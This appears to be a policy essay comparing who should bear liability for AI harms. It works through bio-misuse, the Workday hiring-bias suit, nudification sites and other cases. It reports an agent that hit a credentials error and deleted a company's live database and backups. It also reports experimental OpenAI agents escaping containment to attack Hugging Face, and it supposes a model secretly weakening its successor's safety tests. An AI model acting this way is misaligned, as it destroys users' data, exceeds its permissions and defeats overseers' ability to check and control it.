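### A frontier model helps someone plan a biological attack

This case is hypothetical. Buytaert wrote in *Responsibility follows control* that, as of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model made catastrophic harm much easier, though he thought one eventually would.

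The developer is the least-cost avoider here. It can test the model once, train it to refuse, and watch for suspicious accounts across all its customers. A company that offers the model as a homework helper might notice an odd question, but it would need a biologist to interpret it and would see only its own users' questions. If 1,000 such companies each spent $50,000 a year on screening, they would spend $50 million a year, mostly to repeat the developer's work.

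The developer rule therefore covers the right company, unless the model falls below the threshold, as a specialised biology model would. The EU already has strong powers over the largest models. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2 the Commission has been able to evaluate models and restrict access to them. A deployer rule would mostly burden the homework company, which can't retrain the model.

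Criminal law already forbids biological attacks, which deters people who fear prison. Victims could also sue the developer for negligence, but they would have to show that the model made a real difference to an attacker who might have succeeded without it. If the attacker ran an open-weight copy at home, the best evidence would be on his computer.

Even if victims were certain to win in court, liability might not deter the developer enough. Suppose an attack that would do $1 trillion of damage has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, and a safeguard costing $100 million would halve that chance. The safeguard is worth 0.0005 × $1 trillion, or $500 million, to society. But a developer worth $50 billion can't lose more than that, so the safeguard is worth only 0.0005 × $50 billion, or $25 million, to its owners, and they would rationally refuse to buy it. Economists call this the judgment-proof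 problem, and it is a strong reason to require precautions in advance.

### A hiring tool discriminates

The closest documented case is *Mobley v. Workday*, which began in 2023. Derek Mobley says that employers using Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, and alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability. Workday sells human resources software and is not a frontier developer. It says that the claims are false, that its tools assess only qualifications, and that they don't make hiring decisions. The case is an imperfect match for the test because no court has yet decided who is right and the dispute isn't about a general model configured for hiring.

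Both the vendor and the employer can prevent this kind of harm, but the vendor can often detect it more easily. Suppose a tool passes 20% of applicants under 40 and 16% of older ones. An employer with 50 applicants in each group would expect it to pass ten younger and eight older people, a difference that could easily be chance. A vendor with a million applicants in each group would see it pass about 200,000 and 160,000, a difference that would be very unlikely to arise by chance. However, if the bias comes from something one employer added, such as its description of an ideal recruit, that employer can find and remove it more easily.

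The developer rule covers neither the employer nor the vendor of the hiring system. It might make the general model's developer test for bias, but that developer can't test every employer's version. The deployer rule covers the employer, and also the vendor if it builds on another company's model. A vendor that trains its own small ranking model is neither a frontier developer nor a deployer, so even the combined rule doesn't cover it. The AI Act avoids this gap by placing duties on whoever provides the hiring system, but those duties don't apply until December 2027.

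Existing discrimination law may already cover the vendor. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court refused to treat Workday as an employment agency because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But the court accepted that Workday could be the employers' "agent", because they had plausibly handed it their usual work of rejecting and advancing candidates.

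In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin also let most of the newer claims proceed, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). One is that the software uses "proxy indicators" of disability, such as gaps in employment history. She also ruled that California's law can apply to applicants and jobs in other states, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. If that reasoning holds, one state's ordinary discrimination law could affect how a vendor screens people nationwide.

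Federal law is a less secure basis for these claims. The age claims depend on disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages one group more than another, even if no one intended it. Workday argues that federal age-discrimination law doesn't allow job applicants to bring such claims, and HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have agreed. If the appeals court above this judge also agreed, older applicants would have to prove intent, which is very hard when software sorts the applications.

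In April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to stop pursuing disparate-impact cases. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* mentions that federal guidance on assessing such effects in hiring software was deleted. New York and New Jersey have moved in the opposite direction, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*. Private lawsuits therefore matter more than they used to.

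### An agent deletes a client's records

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental businesses. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a test environment when a credentials problem stopped it. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud host. The deletion destroyed the live data and the backups stored with it.

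PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy of its database. Its founder, Jer Crane, spent hours helping customers rebuild the bookings made since that copy from payment histories, calendars and emails. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage. Railway later recovered the data.

Anthropic trained the model, Cursor built the agent, PocketOS used it and Railway hosted the records. Any of the four could have reduced the risk. Anthropic can train models to ask before deleting anything, but no one can yet make that fully reliable. PocketOS could have kept a recent backup elsewhere.

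Railway was probably the least-cost avoider. As Abdelwahab explains on the company's blog, its dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that people could change their minds, but the API, which agents use, deleted data immediately. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway then extended the delay to the API and began reassessing how much access its credentials give. Crane blamed Railway's design more than the agent.

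None of the three rules covers Railway, because it neither trained the model nor used it. The deployer rule would cover PocketOS and Cursor, and the combined rule would add Anthropic. An ordinary "undo" feature at the cloud host would have helped whether an agent, a tired employee or a hacker caused the damage, so a legislature that thinks only about AI companies can overlook the cheapest precaution.

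Existing law handles this sort of accident fairly well. American courts sometimes judge negligence by Judge Learned Hand's 1947 test, which compares the cost of a precaution with the chance of an accident multiplied by the loss. Suppose a separate daily backup costs $3,000 a year and removes a 1% yearly chance that clients lose $1 million. The expected loss is $10,000 a year, more than the backup costs, so a company that skips it is negligent under this test. The clients would also know whom to blame, have a contract with that company, and probably have logs to prove what happened.

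The contract may limit what they can recover, though, and many courts won't let a business sue a company it has no contract with for purely financial losses. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, covers software and some lost data, but excludes data that people use professionally, such as a car-rental firm's bookings.

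Other companies don't seem to have learned much from the accident. In October, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* described an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season. Requiring deployers to limit agents' permissions and keep separate backups might help, but the EU and Colorado rules on hiring and lending wouldn't impose that requirement.

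### A small modified model makes intimate images without consent

Websites that use AI to make sexual images of real people are well documented. Suppose one of them runs a modified open-weight model far below every compute threshold. The website's operator knows what the product is for and could stop at once. The person who modified the model probably knows too. The original developer may have foreseen the misuse but can't recall the weights.

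The developer rule misses all three. The deployer rule covers the operator, but a duty to assess risks is unlikely to deter someone who built a business on abuse, and combining the two rules doesn't help.

The EU instead bans AI systems based on the harm they do, whatever the size of the model. Since December 2, 2026, the AI Act has forbidden anyone to market or use an AI system that makes child sexual abuse material, or that makes realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without explicit consent. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

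A ban on every system that could produce such images might cover most image generators. The explanatory text of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) therefore describes two cases in which a provider breaks the law. In the first, the system is intended to produce such images. In the second, the images are a foreseeable and reproducible result, and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards against them. Possible safeguards include cleaning the training data, filtering outputs and responding to reports of abuse.

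A deployer breaks the law only if it uses a system to make such material. An advertising agency that uses a badly protected image generator for lawful pictures does not break it, even if the generator once produces a forbidden image by accident. This rule is much narrower than a duty on all deployers and costs the agency nothing.

Open-weight developers must consider foreseeable ways around their safeguards, but only those that need no "significant technical modification". If someone had to retrain the model substantially, the original developer would probably not be responsible, but the company that put the resulting system on the market would be, even if it spent only a few hundred dollars on computing. Lawyers could dispute whether a person who publishes weights without any software has released a "system".

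Enforcement has started badly. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ apps but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still available in the EU on the ban's first day. The ten sites had over 38 million visits in October, more than six million of them from the EU. The only site that seemed to have gone was governed by Estonian law. One day is too short to judge the ban, but the contrast between that site and the other nine suggests officials will struggle most with operators outside Europe.

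The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent these tools from spreading. When an operator ignores the law, app stores, search engines and hosts may be able to act most easily. *Responsibility follows control* notes that websites that distribute models can also restrict access to them. These companies may not have trained or deployed the model, so a law built around those two roles may not cover them.

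Other laws deal with the images themselves. For example, the US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish them and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. The EU's ban still allows criminal prosecution and national privacy claims. But a victim often can't find out who made an image, and a court judgment is worth little against an anonymous operator with no assets the court can seize.

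### A model does damage from inside its developer's company

In a documented case from July 2026, OpenAI's experimental agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI could have contained the agents and watched them more closely. Hugging Face could have defended itself better, but nobody knew whom the agents would attack. Securing one laboratory's tests is surely cheaper than preparing thousands of websites for agents that might escape.

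Only the developer rule fits, and it has to cover models before release and define "incident" broadly. California's reporting duty didn't cover the attack, but OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act, according to a Euractiv report linked from its article *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In August, the Commission used its new enforcement powers for the first time, demanding information from leading developers about safety, cybersecurity and copyright.

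Lawmakers could word a deployer rule to cover a developer's use of its own models. But duties designed for hospitals and employers, such as telling people when AI is used or offering a human review, would not have kept the agents inside OpenAI's network.

Existing law is fairly useful after an attack like this one, because the victim noticed, the culprit is known and OpenAI can afford to pay damages. A negligence claim fits better than a hacking charge, since hacking crimes generally require intent and nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted the attack. The law would help much less with hidden damage. If an in-house model weakened the safety tests for its successor without anyone noticing, no outsider would have a reason to sue until the successor hurt someone, and by then the cause might be impossible to trace.

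### Does existing law make deployer duties unnecessary?

Perault and other supporters of regulating only AI use argue that governments should enforce the laws they already have. The Workday case gives this argument some support, because a court is applying decades-old discrimination law to hiring software without relying on an AI statute. PocketOS's clients likewise had contracts under existing law.

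But a company responds to the damages it expects to pay, which may be far less than the harm it does:

expected payment = harm × chance that the victim recovers the money

Suppose a biased hiring tool costs each wrongly rejected applicant $20,000, and one victim in 100 sues and wins full compensation. The employer then expects to pay $200 per victim. It would save money by refusing a precaution that cost $300 for each victim protected, even though each $300 would prevent a $20,000 loss.

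Collective lawsuits can greatly raise the chance of recovery. In 2025, the court let Mobley notify other applicants over 40 and invite them to join his age claim, but the case is three years old and the central allegations remain unproven. According to Claims Journal, surveys find that over 80% of American employers use AI tools in hiring, yet there has been little litigation. Experts suggest that many applicants don't know an employer used AI, and that suing over new technology is complicated.

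These obstacles are a good reason to require employers to tell applicants when they use AI and to keep records of its decisions. These duties cost little and make the old law easier to use. But they don't help much if the bias appears only when someone compares thousands of applicants, so requiring vendors and large employers to test for bias is also justified.

Proof is also difficult because the model's developer, the vendor and the employer can each blame the others, and they hold most of the evidence. An applicant might be able to show that the tool favours younger people, but not whether the base model, the vendor's ranking method or the employer's instructions caused it. Discrimination law eases this problem when it lets applicants sue over a practice's effects. Negligence law usually requires more detail about who failed to do what.

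Some deployers can't pay for the harm they cause. If a small software firm lost the records of 500 clients and this cost each client $20,000, the damages would total $10 million. A firm worth $1 million has little financial reason to worry about the other $9 million. Legislators could require such a firm to limit its agents' permissions or to carry insurance. An insurer would probably ask about backups before setting a price, and might revise its questions faster than a legislature could revise a statute.

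The claim that existing law is enough is therefore most convincing when business customers suffer an obvious loss, have fair contracts and can sue a solvent supplier. It is weak when discrimination is hidden, or when a small firm could do more damage than it could pay for. Addressing these weaknesses does not require a duty on every organisation that uses AI.

| Harm | Cheapest party likely to obey | Developer rule | Deployer rule | Both | Existing law |
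|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a biological attack (hypothetical) | Frontier developer | Covers it, except for models below the threshold | Covers mainly companies that can do little | Little better than the developer rule | Punishes the attacker; damages may far exceed what the developer can pay |
| Biased hiring tool (*Mobley v. Workday*, unproven) | Vendor for shared flaws, employer for its own settings | Misses both | Covers the employer, and vendors that build on others' models | Adds the model's developer, but misses vendors that train small models | Covers employers and perhaps vendors, but few applicants can tell that they have a claim |
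| Agent deletes records (PocketOS) | Cloud host, then the company using the agent | Covers only the model's developer | Covers the agent's maker and user, but not the host | Covers everyone except the host | Works fairly well if contracts allow claims and the firm can pay |
| Intimate images from a small modified model (websites documented, model hypothetical) | App stores, search engines and hosts, once the operator ignores the law | Misses it | Covers the website, which may ignore it | No better than the deployer rule | EU ban applies at any model size, but operators are hard to reach |
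| Damage from an in-house model (OpenAI's agents) | Frontier developer | Covers it if the duties apply before release | Misses it | No better than the developer rule | Works after an obvious attack, but poorly for hidden damage |
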